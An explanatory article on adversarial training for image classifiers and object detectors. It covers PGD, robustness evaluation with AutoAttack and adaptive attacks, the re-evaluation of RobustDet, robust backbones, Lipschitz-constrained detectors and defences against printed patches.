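# Adversarial training for object detection, segmentation, LiDAR, speech and malware detection

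## What is adversarial training, and what did image classification teach about it?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attack alters the training inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. They have since applied it to object detection, segmentation, LiDAR, speech and malware detection, which differ in what an attacker may change and in what the model outputs.

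An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a model can label an altered photograph of a horse "truck" even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. These limits are part of the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed. For images, it usually caps the change to any one pixel value, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8.

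A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack at a stated budget. Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 50.0% against an attack that used its own gradients, and 64.2% when the attacker had to compute the same attack on a separately trained copy.

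### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and S is the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows. The inner maximization searches for the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss. The outer minimization searches for the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

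For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on an approximation, the inner attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, pixel by pixel, the direction that makes the prediction worse. It moves every pixel a small distance α in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats:

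$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Π denotes the projection step, which pulls the input back. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step equal in size to the whole budget.

A toy example shows one round of training. A picture of a cat has two pixels, with brightness 0.60 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes the score 4 × (first pixel) − 2 × (second pixel) − 1, and a positive score means "cat". The score here is 0.40, so the classifier is right, with a loss of ln(1 + e^−0.40), or about 0.51. The budget is 0.10 and the step length is 0.06. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget, but this example starts from the unaltered picture to keep the arithmetic short. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both raise the loss, so the first step changes each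 by 0.06. The second step would bring each pixel's total change to 0.12, so the projection cuts it back to 0.10.

| Stage | First pixel | Second pixel | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| After attack step 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| After attack step 2, with projection | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Same altered picture after the weight update | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

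Once the score has turned negative, the outer part computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the altered picture, and moves the weights against it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the numbers 4, −2 and −1 become about 4.14, −1.84 and −0.73, and the altered picture counts as a cat again. For a classifier this simple, the attack finds the worst picture within the budget, so with the new weights this one picture still counts as a cat after any allowed change.

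There is no such certainty with a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues argued from experiment that PGD comes close enough. For each of five test images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget. The attack ended at many different points, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

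### What it costs

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. A k-step attack followed by the weight update therefore takes about k + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training. That is three times as many in the toy case, and eight times as many with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The increase in computation is a little smaller, because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

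Two well-known methods reduce the computation this takes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses the fact that one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the input and the weights. Free adversarial training shows the network the same batch several times in a row, updates the perturbation and the weights each time, and makes correspondingly fewer rounds through the data. Fast adversarial training, from *Fast is better than free* (2020), returns to a single FGSM step but starts it from a random point inside the budget, and takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The random start matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained on plain FGSM examples at the larger budgets, their networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD.

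The savings reduced robustness only slightly by the standards of the time. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, the Free network has 41.47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the Fast network, the smallest of the three, has 43.21%, against 44.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, all at a budget of 8/255.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy measured with one attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on inputs where that one failed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

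That drop is small because the network's gradients led attacks to its weak points. Some defences instead cause gradient masking, where the loss becomes flat or jagged around each input. Gradient attacks then miss adversarial examples that still exist within the budget, which makes the robustness score misleadingly high. One entry on RobustBench replaces the network's activation function with a rule that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% in the standard test and 7.40% after thirty restarts of a random search that doesn't use gradients. Several other defences on the same list, from 2019 and 2020, score below 2%.

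The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and needs no tuning. Three of them use gradients: APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, which are variants of PGD, and FAB (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025). The fourth, Square, uses random search instead, so masking gradients doesn't stop it.

AutoAttack still runs the same attacks on every defence, so it can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, would find. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took adversarially trained networks and inserted an operator that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to a new record, but the operator is flat near the average, so its gradient there is zero. Evaluators then ran the two PGD variants with a smooth substitute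 for the operator when computing gradients, and RobustBench now lists those results beside the original ones.

| Network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adaptive attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

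In all three cases, the adaptive attack eliminated the gain and left the network's robust accuracy slightly below where it started. AutoAttack had overestimated robust accuracy by two or three points. The error can be much larger for a defence that masks gradients more heavily, and an evaluation with a few steps of PGD would have missed even more than AutoAttack did.

### Findings on image classifiers

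Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with normally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, but most of those comparisons used similar architectures rather than the same one. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because all thirty robust networks were compared with normally trained ones of the same architecture.

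A few attack steps suffice during training. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss PGD reaches levels off quickly, so extra steps add computation but little benefit. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four of the stronger ImageNet classifiers, all trained against only three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255. Training can also use too few steps. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest network in the series performed worse than the next smaller one until its training attack was increased to two steps. Evaluation uses stronger attacks, and the same four ImageNet classifiers were tested against 100 steps of PGD as well as AutoAttack.

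Robustness is specific to the threat model used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against changes up to a fixed size, and its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger. A network that withstands slight changes to every pixel can also do badly when the attacker changes a few pixels a lot. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing framework, argues that using a single measure of the size of a change hides the worst failures, so it attacks ten ℓ∞-trained networks from the RobustBench list under three measures.

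Longer training can reduce robust accuracy on unseen images, which peaks partway through training and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) argued for stopping at the peak. RobustBench lists that paper's network at 53.42% robust accuracy, nine points above the method of Madry and colleagues, although part of the difference must come from the network being wider.

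Better training losses improve robustness. The best known, TRADES (2019), combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images. A weight on the penalty, β, sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With no extra training data and the same architecture (WideResNet-34-10), TRADES reaches 53.08% robust accuracy on RobustBench, and a loss published in 2024 reaches 57.09%.

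Adding training data has helped more than changing the loss. Another architecture, WideResNet-28-10, is on the list at 59.53% with additional unlabelled images in 2019 and at 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images in 2023. The 2024 loss, with the same architecture and number of synthetic images, added only 0.4 points. The recipes differ in other details, so the comparison is rough, but the larger jump clearly came with the synthetic images.

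The network currently ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench combines all of this. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a very large network with TRADES, using a ten-step attack and 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A normally trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The best figure for ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, is less certain. The top RobustBench entry in Bunzel's survey of July 2026 is a MeanSparse network that scores 62.12% under AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's scores on the CIFAR collections, so the 59.56% of the underlying network is the safer figure. Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for a network of the same type, Swin-L, but they tested it on a sample of 1,000 images, where chance can move the result by about three points either way. *Revisiting Adversarial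 Training at Scale* (2024) makes the highest claim. Its largest network, trained on a huge collection of web images called DataComp-1B, beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. If that record was the same 59.56%, the new score is about 71%.

Scale alone will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations by their estimate, while their best network used somewhat more than 10^21. They also ran a small study in which people looked at attacked images. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted, so the test itself accounts for part of the missing accuracy.

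## How are object detectors adversarially trained, and how robust do they become?

An object detector locates and labels the objects in a picture. For each object, it outputs a box, described by four numbers for position and size, and a probability for every class on a fixed list that includes "background". An attacker can therefore cause more kinds of error than with a classifier. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, show slightly altered photographs in which an undefended detector mislabels a well-placed box, misses a horse and a person, or reports a chair where there is none. The training methods they and others developed assume an attacker who knows the whole network and may change every pixel slightly. A printed patch, which changes one region as much as the attacker likes, is a separate threat.

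Most detectors have two parts. The backbone, usually taken from a network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures, turns the picture into features. The heads use those features to predict classes and boxes. SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), the usual choice in early work on defences, does this in one pass over a fixed set of candidate boxes. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object, then classifying each region and refining its box. Both produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

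A predicted box counts as correct when its class is right and it overlaps a true box by at least 50%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The evaluation sorts each class's predicted boxes by confidence and, after each one, computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall. Suppose the test pictures contain two dogs, and the three most confident "dog" boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is, so average precision is about 0.83, or 83 on the usual scale of 100.

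Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. AP50 is this mean at the 50% overlap threshold, and many detection papers simply call it mAP. The usual tests are PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes and 4,952 test pictures, and the harder MS-COCO, with 80 classes and 5,000 pictures. COCO also uses a stricter score, AP, which averages over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. An undefended Faster R-CNN reaches 62.2 AP50 on COCO but only 40.5 AP.

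### Which loss should the inner attack maximise?

A classifier has one loss, so the inner attack has one thing to maximise. A detector's loss adds up two terms for each of the K objects in a picture:

$$L_{det} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{cls}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{reg}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

The class loss, l_cls, grows as the predicted class ŷ moves away from the true class y, and the box loss, l_reg, grows as the predicted box moves away from the true one. An attack can maximise the class losses, the box losses or their sum, and can weight some objects more heavily than others.

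Zhang and Wang found that attacking either the classification loss or the localization loss damages both outputs. The two heads share a backbone, so a weakness there affects both, and non-maximum suppression combines class scores with box positions. But the gradients of the two losses differ in size and often point in different directions. Zhang and Wang argued that attacking the sum of the losses therefore produces poorer training examples.

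Their method, MTD, starts from a random point within the budget for each training picture and takes one FGSM step that raises the class loss and, separately, one that raises the box loss. It then trains on whichever altered picture has the higher full detection loss. This takes about three times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. On PASCAL VOC, with SSD and a budget of 8/255, MTD reached 29.1 AP50 under an attack on the class loss and 31.9 under an attack on the box loss. Training against the sum of the two losses gave 18.3 and 27.2. MTD also scored higher on clean pictures, 48.0 against 38.7, though both were far below the undefended detector's 72.1.

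A second problem is that one object or one class can dominate the loss. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, noticed that an attack on the total loss often leaves some objects in a picture correctly detected. Their method, CWAT, caps each individual loss at 6, averages the losses within each class and then averages over the C classes in the picture:

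$$L_{CWAT} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j \in c} \big[\min(l_{cls,j},\,6) + \min(l_{reg,j},\,6)\big]$$

Here n_c is the number of candidate boxes that SSD matches to objects of class c. A large object can match several boxes, so without this averaging it would count several times. Only the attack uses the weighted loss, while the update to the model's parameters uses the ordinary loss. On COCO, class weighting raised AP50 under the class-loss attack from 10.0 to 14.2. On VOC it made no real difference (22.4 with it, 22.9 without), and Chen and colleagues point out that most VOC images contain few classes.

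A small example with invented losses shows how the choices differ. A picture contains a bus, which matches three candidate boxes, and a dog, which matches one. The three bus boxes happen to have equal losses. Suppose the budget allowed only three altered pictures, A, B and C:

| Altered picture | Each bus box: class + box loss | Dog box: class + box loss | Sum of class losses | Sum of box losses | Total loss | Class-weighted loss |
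|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 + 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 + 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.50 |
| C | 1.9 + 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 1.85 |

Plain adversarial training trains on C, which has the highest total loss. MTD compares only A, which has the highest class loss, and B, which has the highest box loss, and picks A because its total loss is higher. CWAT picks B, where the dog's loss is highest, because it gives the dog as much weight as the bus. A real attack follows gradients instead of choosing from a list, but the three objectives similarly lead it to different images.

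### RobustDet and the 41.5 that became 0.7

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, changed the network instead of the attack's objective. They had observed that when a robust detector learns from altered pictures, its loss on clean pictures tends to rise, and the reverse. Their detector, RobustDet (also known as AARD), therefore uses different weights for the two kinds of picture. Each of its special layers stores several sets of filters. A small extra network, the discriminator, looks at the picture first and outputs a share π for each set, and the layer then uses the mixture:

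$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\,\theta_i$$

If two sets had shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the layer would mix them nine to one. Training pushes the discriminator to give similar shares to pictures of the same kind and different shares to clean and altered pictures.

On VOC, RobustDet reportedly scored 75.4 AP50 on clean images, two points below the undefended SSD, and 41.5 under a class-loss attack at 8/255. A version that also learned to reconstruct the clean image from its features reportedly scored 45.9 under the same attack. If these numbers had been right, RobustDet would have been far more robust than MTD and CWAT and would have avoided almost all of their loss in clean accuracy.

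In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested the released RobustDet model with a smaller attack step. Earlier evaluations had used FGSM, or PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. A step of that size moves each pixel from one end of its allowed range towards the other, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. RobustDet's AP50 fell to 0.7 when they kept the budget at 8/255 and used twenty PGD steps of a quarter of the budget each, the most damaging of the four step sizes they tried.

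| SSD on PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | Clean AP50 | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

RobustDet did slightly worse than having no defence. Li and colleagues traced the failure to the discriminator, which recognised altered pictures only when the changes were large, so a series of small steps got past it. Dong and colleagues had missed this weakness because they varied the number of steps, from one to twenty, and found the robustness stable, whereas exposing it required a smaller step size. Their overestimate of robustness was much larger than the two or three points by which AutoAttack overestimated MeanSparse.

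The table also shows that MTD and CWAT did no better than plain adversarial training, which maximises the total loss. This contradicts Zhang and Wang's finding that attacking the total loss gives clearly worse training. One possible reason is that Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues began with a working detector. Li and colleagues' retrained MTD may also differ from the original, because they describe it as maximising, for each object, whichever of its two losses is larger, which isn't Zhang and Wang's procedure. Chen and colleagues, who also had to rebuild MTD because no official code existed, measured 22.1 for it under the class-loss attack, against 22.4 for CWAT. Both reproductions of MTD are well below the original 29.1, and neither shows a large gap between the methods.

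RobustDet is still cited as a defence. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to reduce the conflict between clean and altered images. The paper doesn't repeat RobustDet's scores or mention that the defence failed, although it cites Li and colleagues for their findings on backbones.

The re-evaluation scores are still upper bounds on robustness. All three attacks are forms of PGD, and Li and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and partly designed for classification. They also tested whether adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained detector fool another. These transferred examples did less damage than attacks that used the target's own gradients. The opposite often happens when gradients are masked, so this result makes a failure like RobustDet's less likely for their own detectors.

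### Starting from a robust backbone

MTD, CWAT and RobustDet all began with a backbone that had seen only clean pictures, or with none at all, and applied adversarial training only to the detection data. Li and colleagues suspected that this was the main weakness. Adversarial training needs a great deal of data, and detection collections are small: VOC has 16,551 training pictures, while ImageNet has more than a million. Their recipe moves most of the work to ImageNet. It has three parts:

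- The detector starts with a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that others had published.
- The whole detector then goes through Free adversarial training on the detection data, with each batch shown four times in a row. The attack maximises the ordinary detection loss.
- The optimiser is AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's updates, and the backbone's learning rate is a tenth of the heads' rate, so that training doesn't erase the robustness already there.

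On VOC, the recipe raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images and from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class-loss attack. It is unusual for both to rise by more than ten points, because clean and robust accuracy usually trade off against each other. The undefended detector scores 80.4 on clean images, so the drop in clean accuracy shrank from about 22 points to 11. SSD gained less, from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack, perhaps because it works on much smaller images.

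Li and colleagues then varied the parts one at a time:

| Faster R-CNN on VOC: starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Attack on class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| From a normally trained detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
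| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The robust backbone accounts for most of the gain. With the older SGD optimiser and no other change, it raises the score under attack from 19.0 to 29.0. The clearest evidence is the frozen backbone, which was never trained on detection images and still gave 30.0. The learning rate also matters, because most of the robustness gained from the backbone disappeared with AdamW at the full rate.

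Li and colleagues trained a detector with a normal backbone for up to ten times as long, but its robustness levelled off far below that of the new recipe. The recipe also improved MTD and CWAT, to 30.8 and 32.2 under attack, but they were again level with plain adversarial training or slightly behind it.

With Free adversarial training, the detection stage takes about as long as normal training. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps took about ten times as long and scored 68.9 clean and 32.4 attacked, practically the same as Free training. The number of replays shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Two replays gave 75.7 clean and 25.7 attacked, while six gave 64.7 and 31.1, both lower than with four.

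This accounting excludes the time needed to pre-train the backbone. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually takes three to four times as long as normal pre-training. Teams can skip this step by using a published adversarially trained backbone, but they have to do it themselves if they need a new architecture. Li and colleagues believe that Free adversarial training could cut the time to that of normal pre-training, but they didn't test this.

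### How much depends on the backbone?

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with three very different detectors and a budget of 4/255, half of the VOC budget. Besides Faster R-CNN they used FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts boxes directly from points in the picture, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict all the objects as a set. Each pair of numbers gives AP50 on clean pictures and under the class-loss attack:

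| Detector | Undefended | Adversarially trained, normal ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The robust backbone raised all three detectors' scores under attack by 7 to 9 points. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which is about the same size but more robust on ImageNet (48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack against 36.4%), added another 4 to 7 points. To separate the effect of robustness from that of architecture, Li and colleagues also compared two ConvNeXt-T backbones trained with different adversarial training recipes. Faster R-CNN reached 29.8 AP50 under attack with the backbone that had 44.4% robust accuracy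 on ImageNet, and 32.4 with the one that had 48.8%. Progress on robust classifiers therefore carries over to detectors fairly directly.

Li and colleagues concluded from these results that the backbone matters more for robustness than the heads. With the same backbone, the three detectors differ by at most 2.5 points under the class-loss attack. The evidence is weaker under the class-weighted attack, where the detectors with a robust ResNet-50 range from 24.0 for FCOS to 29.3 for Faster R-CNN, a gap about as large as the gain from a better backbone.

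Two further experiments help explain why the backbone has so much influence. In the first, Li and colleagues split a normally trained ResNet-50 classifier into an early and a late half with about the same number of weights, then adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. At 4/255, training the early half gave 38.6% robust accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 9.9% for the late half. A small change to the image tends to grow from layer to layer, so it is easier to suppress early. The same reasoning would apply to a detector, whose backbone comes before its heads.

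The second experiment tested transferred attacks. Adversarial examples made on one detector did more damage to detectors with the same backbone and different heads than to detectors with another backbone. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, saw a similar pattern in undefended models for driving scenes. Their attack, made on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, reduced a segmentation model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5 mAP. A Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0 mAP, even though the two Faster R-CNNs had the same kind of heads.

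If the backbone matters most, it should get more of the computation. Li and colleagues added layers to ConvNeXt-T and made the heads smaller, keeping the speed about the same. Scores under attack rose by about one point, to 33.3 for Faster R-CNN and FCOS and 32.8 for DN-DETR. Clean scores rose by a similar amount.

Even these detectors make many more errors under attack, mostly by missing objects or reporting background as objects. They do worst on small objects. By COCO's stricter AP measure, the detectors with a robust ResNet-50 score only 5 to 6 points on small objects under the class-loss attack, compared with 22 to 27 on large ones. Small objects are already harder to detect in clean images, and the gap remains under attack.

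Li and colleagues also tried the recipe on panoptic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel and separates individual objects. Models are usually scored by panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many segments the model finds with how well their outlines fit. The earlier robust model, by Daza and colleagues, scored 15.9 under a weak attack that reduced the undefended model's score to 12.3. The attack used by Li and colleagues reduced the undefended model's score to 1.5, and their adversarially trained model scored 20.6 under it. The true improvement is therefore probably larger than the 4.7-point difference between the two robust models, but nobody could measure it because the earlier model's weights weren't public. Robust pre-training is also important in ordinary segmentation.

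### Constraining the network instead

Adversarial training makes a detector robust against the kinds of attack it trains on. *LipSSD* tries to limit the effect of any small change through the design of the network. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Distance here means the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. When layers follow each other, their constants multiply, so a network whose layers all have a constant of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD from such layers. They keep the weights of each convolution close to orthogonal, so the layer doesn't stretch its input or shrink it much. They also replace ReLU, the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with a function that sorts values.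 One pooling layer still has a constant of 3, which loosens the overall limit, and the head that predicts boxes is unconstrained. The design therefore gives no guarantee about the final detections, and its robustness has to be measured by attacking it.

The constraint costs clean accuracy. On VOC, LipSSD scores 56.6 AP50 on clean pictures, against 78.7 for a normal SSD. A looser version, SLipSSD, rescales the output of the convolutions, which raises the clean score to 65.1 at the price of a larger Lipschitz constant. Lébé and colleagues compared SLipSSD with MTD and also combined the two. Besides attacks on the class and box losses they used DAG, an older attack that pushes objects towards wrong labels, and three attacks that add false objects, make real ones vanish or change their labels. The ℓ2 budget was 5, on pixel values from 0 to 1:

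| AP50 of SSD on PASCAL VOC | Undefended | MTD | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 78.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Attack on class loss | 0.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Attack on box loss | 1.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| False objects | 0.7 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing objects | 0.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Wrong labels | 0.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

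These numbers can't be compared with the earlier ones at 8/255. Changing every value of a 300 × 300 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 16, well over this budget, but an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

In the table, adversarial training is clearly the stronger defence. SLipSSD and the MTD detector have almost the same clean score, but MTD scores far higher under every attack. The combination beats MTD alone by up to 15 points on the four attacks not used in training, and Lébé and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other. That is true if the attacker uses one of those four. If the attacker can choose the most damaging attack, the combination scores 13.2, below the 15.1 of MTD alone.

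The same experiments show that MTD is sensitive to training details. A close reproduction of the original setup, with batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales features), scored 46.6 on clean pictures and 7.5 under the class-loss attack. With a different optimiser and no batch normalisation, MTD reached the 64.1 and 16.8 in the table. That difference is larger than any between MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training in the tests by Li and colleagues.

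The constraint looks more attractive on narrower tasks. KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, has only three classes here: cars, cyclists and pedestrians. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, SLipSSD scored 80.0 on clean images and 53.8 under the class-loss attack, while the normal SSD scored 79.8 and 22.9. LipSSD lost three points of clean accuracy but scored 65.3 under attack. On LARD, which tests runway detection in simulated views from an aircraft, LipSSD lost almost no clean accuracy, but it scored only 22.4 under attack, compared with 2.6 for the normal SSD. Lébé and colleagues didn't run adversarial training on either collection, so it is unknown whether the constraint would beat it there.

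Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training a normal SSD, but running it afterwards requires no extra computation. The larger drawback is that its constrained layers can't use ordinary pre-trained weights, which rules out the robust ImageNet backbones that accounted for most of Li and colleagues' improvement. Lébé and colleagues suggest pre-training constrained backbones on ImageNet as a next step.

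## Does adversarial training protect detectors against printed patches?

Changing every pixel of a picture slightly requires access to the digital image. An attacker who can only alter the scene in front of the camera usually uses a printed pattern called an adversarial patch. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) traces the idea from patches pasted into image files to a printed board that usually hid the person holding it from a surveillance camera. The camera ran YOLOv2, an early model in the YOLO family of fast one-stage detectors. Later attacks put patches on stop signs and car roofs, or spread the pattern over a whole outfit.

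### What the attacker may change

A patch attack replaces pixels instead of adjusting them. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the attacked picture as

$$x_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

P is the pattern, and A rotates, scales and places it. The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker may change only the pixels inside the mask, but may turn a black pixel white, a change about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255.

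A printed pattern has to work in pictures the attacker has never seen, so attackers optimise one pattern over many pictures, with random changes of size, angle and lighting. They also favour colours that a printer can reproduce, and they favour smooth patterns because a distant camera blurs fine detail.

Even so, printed patches work only under some conditions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, filmed 30 kinds of patch with a phone. Average precision for detecting people rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to 9 metres, and defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, fooled an undefended detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and fooled it in every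 frame between 8 and 4 metres.

### Does training against small changes help?

Training a detector against small changes to every pixel makes its output stable for images close to each training image. A patched image lies far outside that range, so the training guarantees nothing about the detector's output on it. The training may still help if the detector learns more robust features from it.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested this on people, using three detectors that had gone through the robust-backbone recipe at 4/255. They optimised digital patches and digital clothing textures against each detector and compared the results with those of PBCAT, their own method, which trains on patches as well:

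| AP50 for people under attack | Undefended | Trained on small changes | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, clothing (AdvTexture) | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| FCOS, patch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS, clothing (AdvTexture) | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| DN-DETR, patch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
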